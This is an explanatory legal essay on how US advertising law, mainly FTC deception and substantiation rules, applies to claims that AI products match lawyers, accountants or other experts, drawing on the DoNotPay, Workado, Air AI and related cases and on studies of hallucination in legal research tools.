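# Regulating claims that AI products match licensed human experts

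## What these claims say and how advertising law tests them

Companies that sell AI products often compare them to trained people, such as lawyers, doctors, accountants or people with doctorates. An expert comparison claim states or implies that a product performs like, as well as, or better than a qualified human professional. In the United States, such claims fall under general deceptive advertising law, mainly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5. European courts and regulators apply their own statutes.

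These claims take different forms. DoNotPay marketed a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". Workado advertised a program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Air AI told small businesses that one of its products could replace human customer-service representatives. The FTC brought cases against all three companies, according to *One Year In, FTC's “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025), a review of the agency's AI cases by the law firm Benesch.

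A phrase like this can make up to four claims. A status claim is that the product holds a licence or has the standing of someone who does. An ability claim is that it can do what an expert does. A reliability claim is that it does so as consistently as an expert, and a substitution claim is that the buyer therefore needs no expert. "Robot lawyer" suggests ability and substitution, and the word "lawyer" also hints at status. Workado's 98% figure is only a reliability claim and mentions no profession. Air AI's claim is about substitution.

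Each of these claims needs its own proof. Anyone can check status against a public register. One good answer is some evidence of ability. Reliability depends on how often the answers are good, so proving it requires many answers to the kinds of questions customers actually ask, and an honest count of the failures. Substitution requires even more proof, because an expert also notices questions the client forgot to ask and sometimes turns the job down.

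### What a credential certifies

The examination is the part of a professional licence that an AI company can most easily imitate. The rest has little to do with what the holder knows. Most American states license a certified public accountant only after about a year of work that another licensed accountant has verified, and a doctor only after at least a year of supervised hospital training. Lawyers are an exception, since most states admit them on a degree, an examination and a character check. The licence also brings a duty of care, so a client who loses money because an accountant fell below the standard of a reasonably competent accountant can sue for negligence. A state board can suspend or revoke the licence, which gives the accountant a reason to be careful even with a client who would never sue.

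Licensed professionals don't always have to carry malpractice insurance. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to carry it, but most states let lawyers decide. Many professionals do carry it, and when they do, a client with a good claim can collect from the insurer.

Software has none of this by default. Its seller could accept liability by contract or have a licensed professional take responsibility for each answer, but sellers more often use their terms of service to limit their liability. So even a genuine high examination score is relevant to only one part of what a buyer gets from a licensed expert.

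### The deception test

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot for $15 a month under the headline "Tax advice as good as an accountant's". Small grey type at the foot of the page reads "AI can make mistakes. Not a substitute for professional advice." The company's evidence is that its model scored above the pass mark on practice questions for the accountants' licensing exam.

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), such an advertisement is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Courts still use this test. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), an advocacy group's filing with the agency, quotes it from a 2019 federal appeals decision and adds that the FTC need not show that the advertisement actually deceived any consumer.

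The first step is to work out what the advertisement represents. For an express claim, the wording is enough. For an implied claim, the FTC reads the whole document, including how its phrases are placed together, and turns to surveys or expert testimony if that is not enough. The tax headline expressly equates the quality of two kinds of advice. It also implies that the product's advice is reliable, since nobody would call inconsistent advice "as good", and probably that it can replace an accountant's, since the point of the comparison is to save the accountant's fee. The company does not mention that it tested the model only on examination questions.

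The FTC also asks how a reasonable consumer would read the advertisement. An advertiser is not liable for every foolish misreading. The 1983 statement's example, repeated from an older ruling, is the belief of a few people that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. The company might say that by "accountant" it only ever meant an ordinary bookkeeper, since many states let people without a licence use the word. But plenty of reasonable readers will picture a licensed accountant, so the company would have to defend that reading as well. When an advertisement is aimed at a particular audience, such as doctors, the FTC judges it by what that audience knows. Readers of a trade magazine for accounting firms would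 be much better placed to discount the same tax headline.

Materiality is easy to establish in this case. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and the quality of the advice is a central characteristic of a tax advice product.

### Net impression and the small print

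Whether the advertisement is deceptive depends on its net impression, which is what it conveys as a whole to a reasonable consumer, so the company's grey type may not be enough to defend it. In its deception statement, the FTC uses a court's phrase for this, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

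In an old FTC case, the appliance maker Litton had advertised the results of a survey of independent service technicians. Fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies that Litton itself had authorised. The FTC held that this disclosure could not cure the headline, because it changed who the experts were. The FTC accepted another fine-print line in the same campaign, which said that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because it was of limited relevance. "Not a substitute for professional advice" cannot cure the headline either, because it contradicts the claim instead of narrowing it. A narrower headline, such as "Answers to common questions about wage income", would protect the company better than any footnote.

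The agency has recently applied this reasoning to AI. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that steer their systems' answers away from accuracy without telling users. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), disclosures count only if they are prominent enough to change what the consumer would otherwise believe, and they must be more visible the further a product departs from ordinary expectations. The proposal also covers hallucination, meaning false or invented content that a model presents as fact. DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a wrong answer does not in itself breach Section 5, but a company may deceive consumers if it misstates how likely wrong answers are. If the tax chatbot invents a deduction, the error is a product defect,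 and it becomes an advertising problem because the company promised advice that matches an accountant's.

### Puffery

The company might argue that such a headline is puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to take as fact. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, but the defense has limits. A firm that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" pleaded puffery and lost, because the phrase, alongside the firm's other inflated claims, gave buyers one more reason to think the antenna was superior. In a 1963 case about an inflatable swimming aid worn under a bathing suit, the FTC treated the word "invisible" as harmless hyperbole and the word "unsinkable" as deceptive. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 *Duke Law Journal* note that describes the case, attributes the difference to safety.

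Calling a product "your genius tax buddy" would be puffery, but calling its advice "as good as an accountant's" almost certainly would not be, because advice on a given set of facts can be right or wrong, and the product's could be compared with an accountant's. Rewording the claim as expert opinion ("tax experts rate our advice as highly as an accountant's") would not help the advertiser much. The FTC generally treats expert opinion as a representation of fact, because consumers are entitled to rely on experts.

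The company may compare its chatbot with an accountant, but it needs evidence for the result it claims. According to *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (Armstrong, 2021), a 1979 FTC policy statement favours truthful comparative advertising and holds it to the same standard as any other advertising.

### The reasonable basis rule

An advertiser must have evidence for a claim, called substantiation, before the advertisement runs. The rule dates from a 1972 FTC case about Un-Burn, a sunburn product made by Pfizer. Pfizer claimed in television commercials that Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and relieves pain fast. The FTC declined to require well-controlled scientific studies for every such claim, but it held that making a factual claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true. It reasoned that a manufacturer can test a product far more cheaply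 than its customers can, and that customers should not have to gamble on whether the product works.

Pfizer had tested Un-Burn's safety on people, but not whether it numbed anything. For evidence of numbing, it relied on injections of the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which, according to the *Duke Law Journal* note, could hardly show what a cream does on human skin. Pfizer later compared Un-Burn with a neutral substance, but the commercials had promised a particular level of relief. The tests were genuine, but they did not measure what the commercials claimed. The same objection applies to examination scores offered as proof of professional competence.

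The amount of evidence an advertiser needs for a reasonable basis depends on the claim. In its 1972 Pfizer decision, the FTC considered how specific the claim was, what the product was, what could happen if the claim was false, what evidence the advertiser could get, and how much consumers were likely to rely on the claim. The FTC (1984) restated these factors as a list of six in its policy statement on advertising substantiation, and it still uses that list. The table applies the six factors to the tax chatbot.

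| Factor | The tax advertisement |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Factual and comparative, with a named profession as the yardstick |
| Product | Advice that buyers cannot easily check; a mistake may surface only in an audit years later |
| Consequences of a false claim | Back taxes, interest and penalties: serious, but financial |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Cheap help for people who would otherwise pay nobody |
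| Cost of substantiation | Moderate: some hundreds of realistic questions, a panel of accountants, and graders who do not know which answers came from the software |
| What experts in the field think reasonable | Probably a comparison on client problems, rather than examination questions alone |

On these factors, the company would need much more evidence than its practice questions, but nothing like a drug trial. That is a judgment, though, and the Duke note complained early on that an advertiser could weigh every factor in good faith and the FTC could still reach the opposite result. The note also argued that Congress had expected an advertisement's legality to depend only on whether it was true. The rule survived both objections, and Armstrong describes the FTC and the industry's own review body as applying it universally.

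The standard changes when an advertisement cites proof. A line such as "tests prove" or "studies show" makes an establishment claim, and the advertiser must then have at least the level of proof that it advertises. An FTC order against the maker of Bayer aspirin, *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (1983), required a reasonable basis for claiming that a painkiller was therapeutically superior, but two well-controlled clinical tests for claiming that it was *proven* superior. An advertisement can make an establishment claim without using the word "proven". The FTC found that advertisements for Anacin, another painkiller, conveyed proven superiority when read as a whole. The tax company would risk making such a claim if it put a bar chart of its examination score under the headline, because many readers would conclude that somebody had tested the software against accountants, which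 nobody has done.

Evidence gathered after a claim is made does not cure the original violation, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be. This is especially difficult for AI companies because they replace their models often, and a test of an older model may not support a claim about the one on sale now.

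### Who can bring a challenge

The FTC can proceed through its own administrative process or sue in federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act (Fair, 2019). The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Section 13(b) does not let the agency recover customers' money, so civil penalties have become more important. In April 2023 the FTC sent almost 700 companies a notice that they could face such penalties for claims they cannot back up (FTC, 2023). The first recipients were mostly sellers of health products, but the notice covers any marketer's claims about how well a product performs. According to a summary by the law firm Olshan, the first offence it lists is making an objective product claim without competent and reliable evidence at the time. Under the notice, health and safety claims need scientific evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively,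 using methods their profession generally accepts as reliable.

The change of administration in 2025 narrowed the FTC's AI work. In December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, reasoning that possible misuse by customers does not make a tool unlawful. But it still pursues companies that misdescribe what their AI can do, and DiResta documents cases up to the summer of 2026. Jindia and colleagues call the July proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police ideology, yet they write that the FTC "can and should" act against deceptive claims about verifiable performance. They cite its order over DoNotPay's claim to replace a human lawyer as an example of the narrower approach they prefer.

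State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection statutes, most of which resemble Section 5, and need no permission from Washington.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false advertising statute, if the advertising has harmed their business, as an accounting firm that lost clients to the chatbot might. The firm's burden would be heavier than the FTC's, because a competitor must generally prove that the claim is false or misleading, and showing that it lacks evidence is usually not enough. The main exception is establishment claims, where the competitor can win by showing that the cited tests do not support the conclusion.

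Competitors can challenge an advertisement more cheaply through the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body that the industry set up in 1971. The NAD applies the Pfizer factors. Taking part is voluntary and the NAD cannot fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores it to the FTC. The FTC does not automatically defer to the NAD's findings, whether they are for or against the advertiser.

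Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state consumer protection laws, often in class actions. They usually have to show that they lost money. Some state courts, including California's, also require private plaintiffs to show that the claim was false or misleading, not merely that the advertiser had no substantiation for it.

### What a test score can measure

Most of the evidence AI companies have for expert comparison claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark, such as the tax company's practice questions, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI models. Whether a score on those questions supports the headline depends on several other factors.

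Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If the practice questions had been on the internet for years and the model had absorbed them in training, its score would partly measure memory. The test may also be a good measure of knowledge of tax rules but a poor measure of the ability to advise a person if each question states all the relevant facts and offers four answers, because real clients leave out facts, misremember others and do not supply the options.

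Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the share of customers whose tax returns are correct. An exam can have decent criterion validity for people but very little for software. People who pass have usually also learned to ask for a missing document and to recognise questions beyond their competence, because these skills tend to develop alongside the knowledge. Examiners therefore had no reason to test for them, but a model may have the knowledge without these skills.

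A high average score can also hide poor reliability on longer tasks. If a chatbot gets 95% of single questions right, and a tax return involves 20 separate judgments, the chance that it gets all of them right is about 36% (0.95^20). This assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are.

The last thing is the human baseline, which is how well people did on the same tasks. A company compares its model's score with this baseline, and without one, "as good as an accountant's" doesn't refer to anything. The comparison also depends on who the people were and how they worked. They may have been experienced accountants or students, and they may have used their usual software and reference books or worked from memory under a time limit. The tax company relies on a pass mark instead of a baseline. Examiners set the pass mark as the lowest score at which they will let a beginner through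 that part of the process, so a model that reaches it has matched the weakest successful candidate on one exam paper.

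## DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" and the Federal Trade Commission's order

DoNotPay started in 2015 as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It grew into a subscription service that charged members $36 every two months for help with passport photos, discounts and donating plasma for cash, as well as divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims lawsuits. Small businesses could buy a separate plan for $49.99 a month. The subscription details, like most public information about how the product worked, come from the FTC's *Complaint*, which the agency announced in September 2024.

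DoNotPay called its product "the world's first robot lawyer" and told consumers that it could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website warned against "iffy" letter templates and offered consumers an "ironclad" letter tailored to their case. The site also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a quotation calling the robot lawyer's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's, but a high-school student had written it on a site where the newspaper lets young people post their own articles. DoNotPay also planned to use the chatbot in a physical courtroom, but Gizmodo reported that the company dropped the idea in early 2023 after threats from state bar associations.

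### What the FTC alleged

The advertised product was simple. If an assault victim selected the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. At the end of the chat, it invited further questions or concerns, but replied to anything the customer typed with the same message about how to edit a user profile. It then produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be expensive.

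Some disputes can be handled with a half-page letter. California, for example, expects people to ask for their money before they sue in small claims court, and a short letter can do that. DoNotPay promised more than letters. The FTC read its advertisements as claiming that the service applied the relevant law to each customer's facts, used legal expertise to avoid complications such as missed filing deadlines, and detected legal violations on business websites.

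The main charge was that these claims were false or unsubstantiated, so the FTC did not have to prove that the letters were bad. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the accuracy of most of those features, and that it had not employed or retained a lawyer to do so. The agency also objected that the technology, which included a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had not been trained on a complete and current body of American law. This is weaker evidence than the lack of testing, because a system's training doesn't show how good its letters are, and without tests the company could not know.

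A second charge covered claims that the FTC called false. DoNotPay had advertised a tool that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It had also listed features that members could not use, including a customised residential lease.

In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive told the State Bar of California, which was investigating the company for practising law without a licence, that DoNotPay would drop the "robot lawyer" description. In June 2023 the State Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and the company replied the same day that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC found the phrase on TikTok that August and in the Apple and Google app stores that November.

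### The order of January 14, 2025

DoNotPay settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* applies to every internet-enabled product the company controls that purports to provide "Professional Services". The order defines this term broadly, as work that people have traditionally done and that requires either advanced knowledge, usually gained through long specialised study, or talent in a recognised creative field. Federal overtime rules use almost the same words to decide which employees count as professionals. The order's examples include law, medicine and engineering, but also bookkeeping, photography and translation, which people can generally practise without a licence.

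The order's central clause prohibits DoNotPay from claiming, without proof, that such a product operates like a human lawyer or performs a service "like a professional in the relevant field". It also covers any other claim about performance or effectiveness, so the company would need evidence to say that a product "writes your letter in five minutes", though timing it would be enough.

DoNotPay must have competent and reliable evidence for all of these claims when it advertises. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the area. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also meet the field's standards for quality and quantity when weighed with everything else that is known, so DoNotPay could not rely on one favorable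 test and ignore unfavorable ones.

The order's record-keeping clause requires DoNotPay to keep the material it relied on for a claim, and any test, study or customer complaint in its possession that casts doubt on the claim, for five years after the claim last appears. The FTC can demand these records with ten days' notice. But the clause doesn't require DoNotPay to look for evidence against its claims, so a company that never tests its product would have little to keep apart from complaints.

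A separate clause forbids misrepresenting whether a product can check a website or document for legal violations, whether it will save customers legal fees, and what a subscription includes.

The $193,000 payment was small, equal to what about 900 members paid in a year at $36 every two months. DoNotPay also had to email a notice written by the FTC to everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. When the FTC (2024) announced the settlement, it described this notice as a warning about the limitations of the legal features, but the final text is mostly about advertising. It says that the FTC found insufficient proof that DoNotPay operates like a human lawyer, and that the company has agreed to stop making that claim. It does not suggest that customers have a lawyer review DoNotPay documents they have signed, such as prenuptial agreements.

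The order lasts 20 years, until January 2045, and longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company. If DoNotPay breaks the order, it faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which the agency could not have sought for the original advertisements under Section 5 alone. These penalties are probably the most important part of the settlement, because DoNotPay had twice promised California that it would drop a slogan and kept using it.

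### Proving that a demand letter is as good as a lawyer's

Suppose DoNotPay wanted to advertise again that it writes small-claims demand letters like a lawyer. The order does not describe a suitable test, but the FTC named three complications that the company had claimed its product could avoid: statutes of limitations, compensation limits and jurisdiction. A test could start with those and add cases where the client is entitled to more than they realise. Using California law, the cases might look like this:

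| What a lawyer would check | Test case | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for suing | A friend should have repaid a loan, agreed only orally, three years ago; the deadline is two years | Threatening a lawsuit without warning the client that it is probably too late |
| Compensation limit | A client is owed $15,000; individuals can claim at most $12,500 in small claims court | Threatening to sue there for the full amount |
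| Jurisdiction | A Nevada builder botched work on the client's cabin in Nevada | Threatening to sue in the client's home county in California |
| Extra money the law allows | A landlord has kept an $1,800 deposit in bad faith, past the 21-day limit for returning it | Demanding only the $1,800, when a court could add up to $3,600 |

The company should have people play clients who know the relevant facts but reveal them only when asked, because asking questions is a large part of a lawyer's job and the "Sue Now" chatbot barely did it. Lawyers who regularly handle consumer disputes would interview the same clients and write their own letters, using their usual reference tools. Other lawyers would then grade all the letters against a list of serious errors drawn up beforehand. The letters would be formatted identically, and the graders would not know who or what had written them.

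How many letters would that take? Fifty would not be enough. Even if the software made no serious error in 50 letters, its true error rate could still be almost 6%. The appropriate design is a non-inferiority test, a study designed to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. If lawyers make a serious error in 5% of letters, and the company accepts a margin of five percentage points, the usual formula gives

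n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 298

or about 300 letters from the software and 300 from the lawyers. That gives a product that really is as good as the lawyers an 80% chance of passing, and leaves a 2.5% chance of passing to a product whose error rate is a full five points worse. But five points is a generous margin, since it would call the product equal to lawyers while allowing it nearly twice as many serious errors. With a margin of three points, each side would have to write about 830 letters.

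The smaller study would be affordable at about $180,000, slightly less than DoNotPay paid to settle. This estimate assumes that lawyers cost $300 an hour, spend an hour on each client and take 15 minutes to grade a letter, with two graders per letter. The company could reduce the cost by narrowing the claim to, say, deposit disputes in California, but it would then have to narrow the advertisement to match. It would also need to repeat at least part of the test whenever OpenAI changed the underlying model.

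Such a study would support a claim about the quality of letters but not the claim "gets your money back like a lawyer", because landlords may pay when they see a law firm's letterhead, regardless of the letter's quality. To support the second claim, the company would have to send real letters and count the payments.

The last requirement, that the profession generally accept the method as accurate and reliable, is awkward because lawyers have no standard way of measuring the quality of a demand letter. Law relies mostly on the opinions of experienced lawyers rather than the kind of controlled trials medicine has had for decades. Courts use those opinions in malpractice cases to decide whether a lawyer's work was good enough, so a blind review by experienced practitioners would probably satisfy the FTC. Nobody has tried this under the order, though, so DoNotPay would be taking a risk.

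### The limits of the order

The order is vague about method, partly on purpose. It sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and it does not describe the lawyer used for comparison, who could be a recent graduate or a specialist with 20 years of practice. A fixed number would make little sense in an order that covers both veterinary medicine and photography and runs until 2045. Still, two honest companies could read the same clause and design studies of very different quality.

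The order binds only DoNotPay, its successors and people acting with it. Other companies can treat it as a good indication of what the FTC expects, but they can't be in violation of it. The FTC also can't use it as the basis for penalty notices like those it sent to almost 700 companies in 2023, because the statute behind those notices excludes consent orders. Because DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, no judge has decided whether "robot lawyer" is a factual claim or puffery. The company would have had a fair case that the slogan by itself was puffery, but a much weaker one for the surrounding promises about ironclad letters and applicable law.

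The FTC received five comments on the proposed settlement, several of which asked for a stricter order. In its published replies, the FTC (2025) declined to make any changes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, wanted clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, an explanation of how the AI works and limits on data collection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation, asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life, as well as independent evaluations from the developer of the underlying AI system. An anonymous commenter wanted criminal penalties, which the FTC has no power to impose.

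The agency told both groups that its ban on unsubstantiated claims already addressed the deception it had alleged. It saw no need to mandate audits because DoNotPay must have adequate evidence before making claims about performance. Audits would have closed a gap in this requirement, which applies only when DoNotPay makes such claims. If the company sells a letter generator without claiming anything about how well it works, the order does not require it to test the letters.

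Two of the commissioners who approved the settlement welcomed this restraint in statements that appear with the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Melissa Holyoak, joined by the agency's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the case should not discourage products that reduce the need for expensive lawyers. Andrew Ferguson wrote that Congress had not authorised the FTC to regulate AI as such. He declined to endorse California's accusation that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" against software that gave accurate advice. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and the agency's policy has largely followed his statement since.

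### Operation AI Comply and the Rytr reversal

The DoNotPay case was one of five that the FTC presented together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Khan said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the other cases had little to do with expertise. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold online shops that would supposedly use AI to earn their buyers a good income. The FTC put customers' losses at at least $25 million for Ascend and more than $15.9 million for FBA Machine. All five commissioners supported these three cases and the one against DoNotPay.

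The FTC's commissioners split 3–2 over its order against Rytr, a writing tool, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting. The FTC later set that order aside. The majority objected to a feature that turned a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review, including specifics the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first set aside, as Inside Privacy noted. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued that December, the FTC said a supplier can be responsible for its customers' deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that customers will use its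 product to break the law. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had established none of these. The complaint had not identified a single false review that anyone had published. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, the agency added that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

The missing reviews seriously weaken the 2024 case. The pencil comparison is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't generate made-up details about a product its owner may never have used. The decision left the rule against exaggerated claims intact. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", citing the DoNotPay order as its example.

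### Growth Cave and Air AI

The FTC has kept that promise, mostly against sellers of business opportunities. Growth Cave sold software that it said would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026), the FTC alleged that customers had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and type in the messages to potential buyers. In January 2026 the agency announced settlements with the remaining defendants, which ban them from selling business opportunities. The judgments were for $48.6 million, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay. The FTC reported that one of the company's two chief executives had to sell his house and the other had to sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari.

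The Growth Cave order is less strict about AI claims than the DoNotPay order. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2026) bars the defendants from misrepresenting that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient. It requires written evidence for claims about earnings but sets no comparable standard of proof for claims about what the AI can do. DLA Piper found nearly identical wording about AI in the orders that ended the three online-shop cases from Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay remains the most relevant case for claims that compare a product with a professional.

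Air AI's marketing compared its product more directly with a human, although the human was a sales representative. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) reproduces a chart from the company's marketing comparing the "Average Rep" with the software. According to the chart, the representative needs 3.2 months to reach full performance, takes holidays and burns out, while the software is above average from the start, needs no management and "never fails to deliver consistent performance". These claims of ability, reliability and substitution are easier to test than "robot lawyer" because a business can count calls, appointments and sales.

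The FTC alleged that the software often could not place a call, book an appointment or record an email address. Licences to resell it cost between $25,000 and $100,000. One customer who had bought a licence spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The software read aloud parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people and invented answers to questions he had not anticipated.

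Air AI and its operators reached a settlement with the FTC in March 2026. The proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount. The agency had estimated customer losses at roughly $19 million. Payments this small will not compensate many buyers, so the bans are probably the more important part of such orders.

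The agency has also acted against companies that advertised an AI capability they didn't have at all. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to conversations near people's devices. DiResta explains that, according to the FTC, the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

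### Sparing the product and policing the claim

DiResta calls the Federal Trade Commission's policy of leaving AI products alone while acting against false claims about them a "dual approach". The agency's order against Workado and its proposed policy statement of July 2026 both fit this description.

There are good reasons to draw the line there. Section 5 gives the FTC power over deception, but the agency has no special knowledge of how well a chatbot should draft a lease. A cheap, mediocre legal tool may be much better than nothing for people who can't afford a lawyer, if they know what they are buying. The approach also helps honest companies, which lose customers when a competitor can call a form letter "ironclad".

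A bad product can harm customers even if its advertising makes no boast. A tenant who misses a filing deadline because of a chatbot's letter loses the same money whether the website said "robot lawyer" or "letter assistant". The FTC could argue that selling a legal letter implies that it is fit to send, which is reasonable under the net impression test. But the more implied promises of quality the agency finds, the closer it comes to regulating the product itself, which its current leadership says it wants to avoid. Customers who get poor advice from a modestly advertised product will mostly have to rely on state law, including the rules against unlicensed practice that Ferguson was reluctant to see enforced.

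The cases so far have also been easy. DoNotPay had no tests, Growth Cave's customers did much of the work by hand, and Air AI's software struggled to make phone calls. The FTC could win all three without deciding how close to a professional's work a product must come. That decision will be harder when a company has a capable model and a respectable study but advertises slightly more than the study supports.

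## Advertised error rates: Pieces Technologies, Workado and legal research tools

An advertised figure like "98% accurate" means little unless buyers know what the seller counted as an error, what material it tested, how many cases it checked and how carefully. The figure still seems easier to check than a slogan like "robot lawyer", and a seller could hardly call it puffery and must have counted something to arrive at it. Workado, two large legal publishers and Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, all advertised error rates, or promises that amounted to error rates, and each failed to give buyers at least one of those details about its testing.

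### Workado's 98%

Workado, then called Content at Scale, sold a tool that highlighted sentences likely to be AI-generated, mainly so that marketers could rewrite them. From September 2023, unlimited use cost $49 a month. The company claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

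According to the FTC's complaint, the model behind Workado's tool had been trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic prose and put it online for anyone to use. Workado did not train the model further or test it. The company took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and advertised it to people who write marketing copy.

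The students had also published weaker results for non-academic text, on which their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. In its April 2025 press release announcing the case, the FTC called the 53.2% figure the tool's "accuracy rate", and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This was imprecise, because accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model labels correctly, while the 53.2% covers only the AI-written ones.

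Suppose the students had tested 100 human texts and 100 AI-written ones, and that both figures came from this test. The model would have caught 53 of the AI texts and correctly cleared about 96 of the human ones, compared with 50 for a coin toss. About 93% of the texts it flagged would have been AI-written, as would a third of the texts it cleared. The coin toss is a fair comparison for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know how often the tool flags human writing, which neither the 98% nor the 53% figure measures.

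Workado had better evidence than DoNotPay, which had no tests. The students tested on data they had not used for training and reported the results openly. Their 98.3% figure was probably a good estimate for research abstracts written by ChatGPT, but it was deceptive when Workado applied it to blog posts written by Claude.

The FTC approved the final order by 3–0 in August 2025. Like the DoNotPay order, it requires competent and reliable evidence, but it is more specific about testing. The FTC's proposed text from April 2025 requires evidence to be timely as well as sufficient in quality and quantity. Workado must also keep records of where its test data came from, how it prevented overlap with the training data, and why the test data suits customers' expected use of the product. The records must include any confusion matrices, which are tables that count right and wrong answers separately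 for human-written and AI-written text. A confusion matrix for marketing copy would have shown the problem.

Workado also had to email its subscribers a prescribed notice stating that, according to the FTC, the company lacked proof for its 98% claim. The notice omits the 74.5% and 53.2% figures, so subscribers who had relied on the detector would not learn from it how often the tool was wrong.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

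In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, so lawyers had good reason to want a research tool that never invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations, and one of its executives claimed that its method reduced them "to nearly zero".

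The legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for documents that resemble the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This should reduce fabricated information, but errors can still occur if the search returns the wrong document or the model misinterprets the right one.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions before the evaluation so that they couldn't be accused of picking ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy covered points where courts disagreed or the law had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team pasted each question into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and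 Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and into Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research that May. For comparison, they put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 without access to a legal database.

They then graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

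| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

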